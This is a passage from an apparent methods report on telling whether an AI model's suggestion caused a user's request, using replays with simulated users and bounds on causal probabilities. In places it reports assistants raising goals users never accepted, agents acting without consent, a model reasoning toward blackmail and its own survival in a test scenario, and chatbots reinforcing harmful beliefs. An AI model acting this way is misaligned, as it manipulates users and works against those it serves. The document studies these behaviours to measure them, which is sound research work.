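The Grounding Layer raised Sensitivity in all ten combinations of model and memory that Chen and colleagues tried, from 0.06–0.21 to 0.36–0.56. Agents took actions that the user had not accepted, or had accepted only for other situations, in 8–13% of the relevant cases, down from 22–57%. But even the best combination got 44% of pairs wrong, and some of the gain came from the checks rather than the ledger. With MemOS, a version that had the same checks and access to the dialogue but no ledger scored 0.27 with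 DeepSeek and 0.36 with Qwen. Adding the ledger raised these scores to 0.44 and 0.41, though the Qwen difference could easily be chance. The checking step can also fail, and the agent then goes ahead with the action.

For requests for change, a bigger limitation is that the checks apply only to actions. The agent would need confirmation before booking an assertiveness course, but no check would block a reply that begins "Since you're working on being more assertive". Kaneko and colleagues tried to prevent such remarks by instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask about personal details unless the user raised them. This reduced what the records revealed about users to roughly the level without memory, and the replies remained as helpful. The same instruction might also stop the assistant from mentioning goals the user never accepted.

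### Mara's request across two sessions

Suppose version A of Mara's conversation ends with the work on the slides, before she asks for a plan. Three weeks later, she asks for help with a self-assessment for her March review. After the assistant's first reply, she asks for a plan to become more assertive.

| Stage | Memory without sources | Memory with a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| After session one | "Mara wants to be more assertive at work" | Goal: be more assertive. Proposer: assistant. Status: pending. Evidence: the remark after the email, and her next message, which does not answer it |
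| Assistant's first reply in session two | "Since you're working on being more assertive, put that down as a goal" | The assistant leaves the goal out, or asks whether she wants to pursue it |
| After her request | The entry stays the same | Status: confirmed, with her request as evidence. Proposer: still the assistant |

Without the ledger, an evaluator who sees only session two and the stored memory will probably conclude that Mara brought a long-standing goal to the assistant. The assistant mentions assertiveness first in that session, but it appears to be recalling something she had told it. An evaluator who counts the memory among her earlier statements would classify the goal as backstory-supported, which lowers the intrusion rate of her request from one half to zero.

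With the ledger, the evaluator can find the original remark and see that she had not responded to it, but still can't tell whether she would have asked for a plan anyway. If the assistant asks in session two whether she wants to pursue the goal, it respects her right to decide but also raises the idea a second time. Her request could then depend on the first remark, the question, or both.

Even after Mara agrees to the goal, the ledger must also record that the assistant proposed it. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, has a stricter rule for most kinds of memory, under which the system may store only what the user directly stated or explicitly confirmed. That rule would have kept the goal out of memory after session one. Once Mara had said yes, however, it would let the system store "wants to be more assertive" without recording who suggested it. That entry is enough for an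 agent deciding whether it may act, but an evaluator studying seeded requests also needs to know who proposed the goal.

### What to ask for in the logs

An evaluator should ask for records showing who proposed each stored item, in which turn they proposed it, and in which turn the user accepted it, if the user did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, recommends also recording each memory's timestamp, supporting evidence and update history. The log should also show which memories the assistant received before each reply, because a stored goal cannot have shaped the conversation if the system never retrieved it.

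Some commercial logs partly show where a stored memory came from. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced 2,050 memory entries in donated ChatGPT histories to the user message just before each one. For 96% of the entries, they found no explicit request to remember anything. They also judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had provided, so most entries were probably not misattributed suggestions. But the message that triggered an entry may not contain the idea that was stored. In Mara's case, the trigger could be her question about the slides, with the suggestion in the assistant's turn before it. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, quote OpenAI's description of a newer background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. An entry made that way may have no single triggering message.

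If the logs don't record who proposed the content of a memory but the old transcripts survive, a language model can try to trace the memory to its source. Zhan and colleagues' best system agreed with another model's reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, but almost all of those memories came from users or software tools. Only 19 came from the assistant, and the system labelled 13 of them correctly and attributed four to the user. The overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the system identifies memories that came from the assistant.

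*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that the evidence a memory system attaches to an entry can omit earlier dialogue that supports it. If the ledger has no turn in which Mara accepted the goal, she may never have agreed, or the software may have missed a session in which she did, and only the full transcripts can show which.

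## Replaying a conversation without the suggestion

Neither a transcript nor a ledger can show what Mara would have done if the assistant had only rewritten her email. The most direct way to estimate that is to return to the turn with the suggestion, remove it and continue the conversation from there. Mara cannot have the conversation again, so a user simulator (a language model that writes the user's turns) takes her place. Each continuation is called a rollout, and one that starts without the suggestion is called a counterfactual rollout. The results apply to Mara only to the extent that the simulator behaves as she would.

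### The procedure

A replay of version A, in which Mara had said nothing about wanting to be more assertive, has six steps.

1. The evaluator picks the suggestion turn, here the one with the rewritten email and the remark about assertiveness.
2. The evaluator freezes everything before that turn, including the system prompt and any stored memories the assistant received.
3. The evaluator prepares two versions of the turn, called arms. One keeps the remark, and the other ends after the rewritten email.
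4. From each arm, the simulator writes Mara's next message, the assistant answers, and the two continue for a fixed number of turns, say ten each. The evaluator repeats this many times, because both models produce different text on each run.
5. A judge who doesn't know which arm a rollout came from answers the same question about each one: does the user ask for help becoming more assertive?
6. The evaluator compares the share of rollouts with the request in the two arms.

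Both arms need fresh rollouts, because comparing the real log with simulated ones would mix the effect of the remark with any difference between Mara and the simulator. The evaluator should also fix the judge's question in advance. Otherwise, the evaluator could count "help me say no more often" as a request for assertiveness in one arm and overlook it in the other. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of experiments in which they edited a prompt and resampled a language model's responses. They set a yes/no question before the first edit and used it unchanged for every batch of 30 responses.

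The remark may have shaped the six real turns about the email and the slides. If so, keeping those turns while deleting only the remark and regenerating Mara's request would carry part of the remark's effect into the arm without it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of carry-over in a language model's written reasoning. The researchers used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made the model more likely to pick a wrong answer. They copied the opening part of the reasoning it had written with the hint into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though that reasoning never mentioned the hint.

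The simulator's description of Mara must also come only from what preceded the suggestion. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an error called front-loading, in which a simulated user asks at once for something the real user wanted only later. In one session, a person setting up a voice assistant accepted a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. The simulated user asked for the later choice straight away. If Mara's description comes from the whole log and includes her wish to be more assertive, the simulator will probably ask for a plan in both arms, and the suggestion will seem to have had no effect.

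### What to put in the suggestion's place

Removing the suggestion leaves a choice about what the assistant says instead, and each alternative tests something different.

| After the rewritten email, the assistant adds | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether Mara would have asked if the assistant had stopped there |
| A neutral sentence: "This version is about half as long" | Whether the content of the remark mattered, or any extra remark would have done |
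| The observation alone: "You apologise three times in this draft" | Whether naming a goal added anything to pointing out the habit |
| A different suggestion: "You could work on delegating" | Whether assertiveness in particular mattered, or Mara takes up whatever goal the assistant names |

Deleting the suggestion is the edit that most closely matches the definition of a seeded request. It works well when the suggestion is a separate sentence at the end of a turn, and less well when it runs through the whole answer. Replacing the suggestion with a different one requires separate counts of requests about assertiveness and requests about delegating. Version D needs a condition that keeps the first plain remark and removes the sales pitch.

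The replacement should be something the assistant could plausibly have written. Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing things like doubt or ethical concern into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other contexts had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of the insertions of its own sentences.

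An evaluator can follow this example by having the assistant regenerate the suggestion turn many times and keeping only the versions that contain no suggestion. Some versions will repeat the old idea in new words, such as "you could be firmer with him". These must be discarded because a replacement that resembles the original gives little information about whether the original mattered, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes about the same kind of resampling.

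Using several wordings also makes the result more useful. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, point out that standard estimates of cause and effect need every option to have some chance of occurring in every context, and that most exact sentences have practically none. They therefore study the effect of a property that many texts can share, such as formality. In a replay, the property would be suggesting that the user become more assertive, whatever the wording.

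Edits can easily change more than the evaluator intended. For example, removing the remark about assertiveness may also make the assistant's tone colder. Karvonen and colleagues checked their own edits with a model judge and discarded about 10% for changing more than one factor. They also had a second agent redo each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the results replicated. Both checks would suit a replay, since a finding that depends on one editor's phrasing is weak evidence of the suggestion's effect.

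### One remark or a general policy

The procedure above tests one turn. After the edit, the assistant behaves as usual and may bring up assertiveness again two turns later. A test of the assistant's policy (its general way of responding) starts from the opening message and compares the usual assistant with one that never suggests personal goals unprompted. This policy test is more useful to a company deciding how its product should behave, but the one-turn test is the one that concerns Mara's request.

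In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran a one-turn test on messages that real people had sent to an AI coach during a board game. They kept the history and the board fixed and changed as few words as possible. Changing a question about the next move into one about the last move raised the share of replies that described the state of the board from 16% to 94%. When they repeated the test with other assistants, changing "is this a good move?" to "what should I play?" made one model 18 percentage points more likely to give the answer and another 55 points more likely. Results from a replay with one assistant may therefore not carry over to the next version of the same product. Replaying Mara's conversation requires a simulated user because the replay measures what the user writes, whereas this experiment measured the assistant's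 next reply.

*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows mathematically that, given the conversation so far, the probability of the user's next message does not depend on the policy that produced the assistant's earlier turns. A policy test can therefore use the same simulator for both policies. But the conversations soon diverge, so the evaluator has to generate new user messages under each policy. If the evaluator reused Mara's real messages, she would be answering remarks that the other assistant never made.

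The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a remark raises the rate of requests by 30 percentage points wherever the assistant makes it, but the assistant makes it in only 2% of conversations. The policy then adds about 0.6 requests per 100 conversations. Conversely, if an assistant mentions assertiveness ten times, removing any one mention might not change the rate of requests, even though removing all ten would change it a lot.

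### From request rates to one person's request

Let p1 be the share of rollouts with the request when the suggestion is present, and p0 the share when it is absent. The effect of the suggestion is p1 − p0. With n1 and n0 independent rollouts in the two arms, its standard error is:

*√(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0)*

The effect describes what happens on average across rollouts. Mara did ask, though, and the evaluator wants to know how likely it is that she needed the suggestion to do so. This is the probability of necessity: the chance that a request which did follow a suggestion would not have occurred without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper originally written in 2000, show that frequencies alone do not generally determine this probability but do limit it:

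*max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)*

The following figures are invented, with 200 rollouts in each arm.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with the suggestion | 80 of 200 (0.40) | 80 of 200 (0.40) |
| Requests without it | 20 of 200 (0.10) | 60 of 200 (0.30) |
| Effect | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Standard error of the effect | about 0.04 | about 0.05 |
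| Lower bound on necessity | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound on necessity | 1 | 1 |

In version A, at least three-quarters of the requests that followed the suggestion depended on it. In version B, where Mara had already complained that she always gives in, the probability that her request depended on the suggestion could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. Suppose that of 100 people in her position, 40 would ask with the suggestion and 30 without it. If the 30 are all among the 40, only 10 of the 40 needed the suggestion, which gives 0.25. If the 30 are different people, who would have raised the matter themselves but lose interest once the assistant brings it up, all 40 needed it, which gives 1. The request rates are the same in both cases, so more rollouts would not tell them apart.

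More rollouts do make the estimates of the bounds more precise. With 200 rollouts per arm, a 95% interval for the lower bound is about 0.61 to 0.84 in version A and about 0.02 to 0.43 in version B. The estimate of 0.25 for version B is therefore imprecise, and the data barely rule out that the suggestion had no effect.

The upper bound is informative when most people would ask anyway. If the request appeared in 90% of rollouts with the suggestion and 60% without it, the probability of necessity would lie between 0.33 and 0.44. The effect would be 0.30, as in version A, but a person who asked after the suggestion would more likely than not have asked without it. An evaluator who reported only the effect would miss this difference.

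#### What the bounds assume

The bounds assume exogeneity, meaning that whether the suggestion occurs is unrelated to how the user would respond with or without it. This holds by design in a replay because the evaluator assigns each rollout to an arm. It would fail in a simple comparison of real logs with and without the suggestion, since assistants presumably recommend assertiveness more often to people who write apologetic emails. The formula also treats the suggestion and the request as binary.

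Tian and Pearl illustrate the danger with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 without it. The lower-bound formula gives only 0.125 for these figures. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Together, the two sets of figures put the probability of necessity at 1 for someone who chose the drug and died, because they imply that patients who were going to die anyway had avoided it. The trial measured the drug's effect on patients in general, who differed from those who chose to take it.

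Freezing the conversation partly protects against this problem. If the assistant saw only the frozen text, nothing else about Mara could have affected whether it made the suggestion. That protection disappears if the assistant also used a stored memory that the evaluator does not have. The simulated users would then represent everyone who might have written those messages, while the real suggestion went to someone the assistant knew more about.

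Under a second assumption, monotonicity, the suggestion never stops anyone from asking. The lower bound is then the exact probability of necessity, which is 0.75 in version A and 0.25 in version B. Epidemiologists often make the equivalent assumption about harmful exposures, but it is harder to defend for personal advice. Some people drop a plan when someone else recommends it, and a remark about apologising too much could easily annoy someone who was about to raise the subject. Without a reason to rule this out, the evaluator should report the bounds.

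*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that further information about the user can narrow the bounds. Suppose the 100 people in version B fall into two equal groups. In the group that has complained about work before, 70% ask with the suggestion and 60% without it. In the other group, the figures are 10% and 0%. The overall rates are still 0.40 and 0.30, but at least 30% of the first group must be people who ask either way, because 70% and 60% add up to 130%. The upper bound for all 100 people therefore falls from 1 to about 0.63. If the evaluator knows which group Mara belongs to, the bounds for her are narrower. They are 0.14 to 0.57 if she is in the first group, and exactly 1 if she is in the second.

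The formula covers one suggestion and one alternative. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives bounds for causes with more than two values, which apply to a replay that compares silence, a neutral sentence and a different goal together. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that these bounds are the tightest possible without more data or stronger assumptions.

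Two hundred rollouts of Mara's conversation are evidence about only one conversation. To learn about an assistant's suggestions in general, the evaluator needs many logs and has to group the rollouts by log when calculating uncertainty. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, did this for simulated conversations based on 100 scenarios. They also found that the effects changed with the model playing the user, which is a reason to run the replay with more than one simulator.

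### A branching test with mental-health chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment to this procedure. The researchers simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with psychological vulnerabilities such as depression or mania. A model scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, including reinforcing harmful beliefs and helping to plan risky actions. The researchers then looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and was followed by another exchange. They branched 518 eligible conversations at that point, although the caption to their plotted results gives 482.

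In one test, they rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply to put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning than one generated after the original message. The other test more closely resembles removing a suggestion. They replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer version, then had the simulated user and the chatbot continue the conversation from both the original and the rewritten reply.

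The safer reply lowered the concern score of the chatbot's next reply. Over five further chatbot turns, the branches differed by an estimated 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, and the difference did not shrink significantly. One changed message can therefore affect a conversation several turns later, which matters for Mara, who asked for a plan in her fourth message after the remark. The average difference was small, perhaps because the simulated users, who were instructed to draw out unsafe replies, steered both branches back toward the same subject.

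These scores describe what the chatbots did. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not measure whether users in the two branches made different requests, so the experiment gives no estimate of p1 or p0 for a request for change. It also replaced replies that had already gone wrong with deliberately calming ones. An ordinary remark about assertiveness might have a larger or smaller effect, and simply deleting a reply might have a different effect. An evaluator could easily adapt the design by keeping the branches and having the judge assess the user's messages instead of the chatbot's.

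### Writing the alternative instead of running it

A cheaper approach is to have a model write down what the user would have done without AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use this to measure how much work people hand over to AI tools. Their software turns a recording of someone's screen and keystrokes into a list of steps and finds those in which the person used AI. A language model then replaces each of these with the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same result unaided. If the real workflow has n steps and the version without AI has m, then:

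*offloading score = (m − n)/m*

Suppose someone finishes a task in 10 steps, 2 of them with AI, and those 2 would have taken 12 steps by hand. Without AI, the whole task would have taken 20 steps, so the score is 0.5.

The researchers tested the measure on 40 freelance developers, who had one or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, and the average score was higher in the one-hour group, at 0.451 compared with 0.308 (p = 0.018). Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from AI, did not clearly differ between the groups. People who checked a sample of the model-written steps rated over 85% of them at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility.

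The method's main difficulty with seeded requests is that it keeps the person's goal fixed. It estimates how a developer would have built the same feature by hand, but not whether the developer would have wanted that feature without the AI's advice. In Mara's case, it could estimate how much work the assistant saved her in drawing up an assertiveness plan, but it would assume that she wanted one.

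The imagined workflow is also that of an average user. Padmakumar and colleagues chose this partly because there is too little history on each person to estimate a personal workflow reliably, and they acknowledge that skills and habits vary widely. An average can work well enough for comparing two groups, since many of its errors will affect both groups alike. But it is weak evidence about one person, and one plausible story about what Mara would have done next is not enough to estimate the probability that she would have asked.

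### Hastened requests

Some suggestions only make a user ask sooner for something they would have asked for anyway, so the result of a replay depends on how long the evaluator lets it run. The evaluator can see this effect by recording the turn at which the request first appears in each rollout. The figures below are invented.

| Request has appeared by | With the suggestion | Without it | Effect | Lower bound on necessity |
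|---|---|---|---|---|
| User turn 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| User turn 10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| User turn 20 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An evaluator who stopped at turn 5 would conclude that most of the requests depended on the suggestion, but one who waited until turn 20 would find hardly any effect. Since both conclusions would be correct for the period they cover, evaluators should publish the whole table and choose the main cut-off before running the replay. Rollouts in which the simulated user leaves early should count as conversations without a request. Excluding them would distort the comparison if the suggestion made users more or less likely to continue.

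If a suggestion only makes a user ask for something sooner, how much that matters depends on the request. Getting a low-salt recipe two days early does little harm. Sending a resignation letter during a bad afternoon may do more, even if the person would have resigned within the year. A replay provides little evidence about what a user would have done over several months, because a simulated user has no performance appraisal next spring and no friends to talk to unless the evaluator invents them.

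### Redundant suggestions

A suggestion can also appear harmless because another one would have had the same effect. Suppose the assistant mentions assertiveness twice, and the evaluator runs four arms with these invented results.

| Suggestions present | Share of rollouts with the request |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.42 |
| First only | 0.40 |
| Second only | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either suggestion alone lowers the rate by 0.02, so the lower bound on its probability of necessity is only about 0.05. Removing both lowers the rate by 0.32, and the lower bound for the pair is 0.76. An evaluator who tested the suggestions only one at a time would find neither responsible and miss their combined effect. Tian and Pearl caution that the probability of necessity is too crude a measure for causes that work through several stages. For repeated suggestions, the evaluator should at least remove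 them all together as well as one at a time.

If the evaluator deletes the remark after the email, the assistant may make a similar one while helping with the slides, even if the real log contains no second suggestion. Macar and colleagues found the same problem in model reasoning, where a deleted idea often returned a few sentences later. They resampled until the idea no longer appeared and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important when the researchers removed an idea only once. When they kept it out of the reasoning altogether, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail appeared more important than the rest, and those about its own survival had almost no influence.

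An evaluator can let the assistant make the remark again in the replay to test whether this particular remark mattered, given how the assistant normally behaves. But blocking the remark is better for deciding whether the assistant planted the idea, because it tests whether Mara would have asked if the assistant had never raised the subject. To block it, the evaluator should regenerate any assistant turn that brings up assertiveness before Mara does. Discarding the whole rollout instead would make p0 too low, because the assistant is most likely to return to the subject when Mara has been hinting at it, and she is also most likely to ask unprompted in those conversations.

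### Predicting the result from the transcript

Replays take some effort, which we could avoid if a careful reader could tell from the log whether removing the suggestion would have mattered. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well language models make such judgements about other language models. The predicting model read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated whether the edit would change the frequency of a certain behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers then compared its answers with the results of running the edited prompt.

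Three leading models scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, correctly classified 73% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74% of those that did not. These were relatively clear cases, because the researchers had kept only edits that shifted the behaviour by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, and had filtered out those with vague or tangled causes. Mara's invented effect of 30 points in version A would have been excluded.

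Another of their tests is closer to a seeded request. The target model answered a question that came with a cue, such as a user's opinion about who was at fault in a quarrel, and its answer always agreed with the cue. The predictor had to predict whether the answer would change if the cue were removed. An assistant-first request poses the same problem, because it matches the suggestion whether or not the suggestion caused it.

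| Target model and type of cue | Cue mattered, and the predictor noticed | Cue made little difference, but the predictor thought it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, user's opinion on a quarrel | 67% | 12% |
| Smaller model, cue in a multiple-choice question | 75% | 10% |
| Larger model, user's opinion on a quarrel | 32% | 3% |
| Larger model, cue in a multiple-choice question | 62% | 3% |

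The predictor, again Opus 4.8, seldom raised a false alarm but missed between a quarter and two-thirds of the cases in which the cue had made the difference. A judge that made the same errors would often conclude that users had wanted the change all along. The smaller model, when predicting its own behaviour, initially predicted that nearly every cue mattered. After training on the results of other experiments, it caught 82% of the influential opinions, with 9% false alarms. Researchers could similarly train a judge on replays of conversations, but it would learn to predict the simulator, including any mistakes the simulator makes about people.

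All of these subjects were models, so the researchers could check each prediction by running the same model again. Nobody can do that with Mara, and her transcript leaves out most of what was on her mind. There is little reason to expect a reader to do better with people, and some reason to expect worse. Karvonen and colleagues add that some results may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Their investigations, each with several edits, cost roughly one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. At that price, a reader's judgement is most useful for choosing which conversations to replay. The evaluator should also replay some that the reader considered harmless, since any cases the reader missed will be among those.

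## How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

To estimate what Mara would have done, a replay needs a simulated Mara who not only sounds like her but also reacts to the assistant as she would, both with the remark about assertiveness and without it. The replay will overstate the influence of the assistant's suggestions if the simulator takes them up too readily, and understate it if the simulator hardly reacts to what the assistant writes.

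Some of the simulator's errors cancel when the evaluator subtracts one arm from the other, so the simulator does not need to be perfect. The invented figures below give the share of users who ask for help with a change.

| | With the suggestion | Without it | Effect | Lower bound on necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Simulator that asks too often in both arms | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
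| Simulator that takes up suggestions too readily | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Simulator that barely reacts to suggestions | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The simulator that asks too often overstates the request rate by 20 percentage points in each arm but estimates the effect correctly. Its lower bound on the probability of necessity is far too low, because the bound is the effect divided by the request rate with the suggestion, which is too high. A constant error therefore cancels in an estimate of the average effect but not in an estimate of whether one person's request depended on the suggestion. Of the other two simulators, one overestimates the effect and the other underestimates it.

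### User drift

In a simulated experiment, the two arms may contain different people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A prompt states only a few facts about a user, and the language model fills in the rest from everything else in the text, including what the assistant said. Suppose two health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man, one in technical terms and the other more generally. To keep each conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

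In an experiment with people, participants have their traits before the treatment, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average. A language model simulating a user fills in unspecified traits only after reading both the user's description and the treatment. It learned from ordinary text, where what happens to people is related to what they are like. The treatment therefore serves as a clue to the user's character and can change traits that should have been fixed beforehand.

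To put this formally, let L be the stated facts about the user, X all the user's traits, A the arm (1 with the suggestion, 0 without it) and Y the outcome. An experiment with people measures this average in arm a:

*∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L) dX*

A simulated experiment measures this one:

*∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L) dX*

The first factor in each formula is how people with given traits respond, and the second is how common those traits are. The mix of traits is the same in both arms with real participants, but can differ between arms with simulated ones. When it does, the measured effect equals the true effect plus a selection bias, which may be positive or negative.

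In Mara's case, a simulator shown the remark about assertiveness may begin to play a timid person. People usually give that advice to someone they think is timid, often because they know the person well. The simulator may interpret the assistant's remark the same way, even though the assistant had only three apologies to go on. Suppose half the people who could have written Mara's messages are timid. Of the timid ones, 60% would ask for a plan after the remark and 20% would ask without it. Of the others, 20% would ask after the remark and none would ask without it.

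| | Timid users, with the remark | Timid users, without it | Requests with the remark | Requests without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix in both arms | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| User drift | 70% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Here the simulator predicts every reaction correctly but still overestimates the effect by 0.12, because it has changed the kind of person who is reacting. Drift could also hide an effect, for example if the remark led the model to play someone who resents advice. Mara's earlier messages give the model more information than an age and a sex would, which should limit the drift. But people leave many of their reasons out of their messages, so the model still has to guess many of them.

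#### Checking for drift

An evaluator can look for drift by asking the simulated users about something the suggestion could not have changed. Epidemiologists call such a measure a negative control outcome. If the answers differ between the arms, the arms probably contain different people. Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance, where Z is the answer to the control question and the sum runs over all possible answers:

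*distance = ½ · Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|*

The distance is 0 if both arms give the same distribution of answers and 1 if their answers do not overlap. For Mara, the evaluator could pause each rollout after the assistant's turn and ask her, in a separate branch, whether she refused a colleague's request last month. If 60% of the answers are "no" in one arm and 40% in the other, the distance is 0.20. With 200 answers per arm, chance would produce a distance of about 0.04 on average, so 0.20 would be clear evidence of drift.

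A control question about Mara's citizenship would probably miss a drift toward timidity. Asking whether she is shy could detect it, but the remark might also change a real person's answer, so a difference would be weak evidence of drift.

Lin and colleagues ran this check on six models. In one experiment, simulated survey respondents read a statement for or against prioritizing border enforcement, then answered a question about illegal immigration. In two others, an assistant praised or disparaged a book or a film, and the simulated users said how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions covered details such as race, political party and whether the user had already heard of the title. Most models drifted substantially. In the film experiment, two of the weaker models drifted very little, which fits the researchers' view that drift comes from skill at inferring context.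 But the smallest model drifted most in the survey, so it is unclear whether better models will make the problem worse.

#### Adjusting the persona

Drift arises from traits that the description leaves open, so Lin and colleagues reduce it by filling in more of them:

1. Run both arms and measure the distance on the control questions.
2. If the average distance exceeds a chosen threshold, ask the simulated users in both arms about further traits.
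3. Pool the answers from the two arms, draw one set at random for each persona, and add it to the description used in both arms.
4. Start again with the fuller description, and stop when the distance falls below the threshold or the budget runs out.

This reduced drift overall in the survey and for many models in the book and film experiments, but it did little for some models, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased drift in several models. Religion and topic-related questions were more useful.

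For Mara, the evaluator should therefore add facts about how she deals with colleagues before adding her income. The description should not say that she wants to be more assertive, because the remark could create that wish in a real person, and fixing it in both arms would remove the effect under study. Adjustment only makes the two arms comparable with each other, and the simulated users in them may still behave unlike any real user.

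### Pushback in real conversations

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared simulated and real reactions in WildChat conversations at moments when the assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A simulator generated the user's next message from the conversation up to that point, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the original position.

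In 1,777 conversations, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, built on GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Huang calculates a "stance gap" by taking the difference between the two rates for simulated users and subtracting the same difference for real users. Here the gap is −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.08. A simulator that pushed back too often by the same amount in both situations would score zero.

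Other simulators did better. The table gives their rates and those of real users in the same conversations.

| Simulator | Simulated: challenge / endorsement | Real: challenge / endorsement | Stance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% / 27.1% | 20.5% / 8.2% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% / 25.6% | 19.7% / 7.9% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% / 7.1% | 21.2% / 9.4% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% / 33.0% | 21.4% / 9.4% | +0.05 |
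| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% / 23.6% | 21.2% / 9.4% | +0.08 |

As simulated users, Opus and Sonnet pushed back far more often than real users did, but their behaviour changed with the assistant's stance in roughly the same way. The results for the three Claude models come from only about 200 conversations, so the differences among them are uncertain.

Luna seems to have reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model rated wrong, Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Luna was often disputing an opinion held by the user it was playing. For example, one user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. When the assistant agreed, the real user repeated the argument, but Luna explained why it was mistaken. Showing Luna real replies from similar situations did not help. Telling it to use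 only knowledge the user had shown made it respond to the assistant's agreement or disagreement much as real users did. However, the same instruction also told Luna to react to whether the assistant agreed, which may explain the change.

If a simulator fails to reproduce the resistance that a critical remark provokes, a replay will make the remark look more persuasive than it is. This could affect a replay of Mara's case, but she had not stated a position for the assistant to challenge, so the size of the stance gap does not apply to her.

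The gap is also somewhat uncertain. Nobody randomised the assistant's stance, and Huang selected challenges and endorsements in different ways. In the largest batch selected by a single method, the gap was −0.08, and its interval only just excluded zero. Luna also often answered a challenge by saying the assistant had misread it ("I meant ..."). Counting about half of these replies as pushback shrinks the overall gap to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them removes it. Models did all the labelling, and one alternative judge found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations.

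### Simulated users agree too readily

Readiness to accept advice bears more directly on seeding, and simulated users can be much readier to accept it than real ones. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users. The tasks were planning trips, meals, gifts and how to learn a new skill. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's suggestions in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people. For learning a skill, the task closest to a request for change, the figures were 99.4% and 5.3%.

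People who made no promise may still have followed the advice, so these figures do not measure how often anyone acted on it. The models are also fairly old. But a simulator with this tendency would inflate requests mainly in the arm with the suggestion, since the other arm has no suggestion to accept, and the replay would then overestimate seeding.

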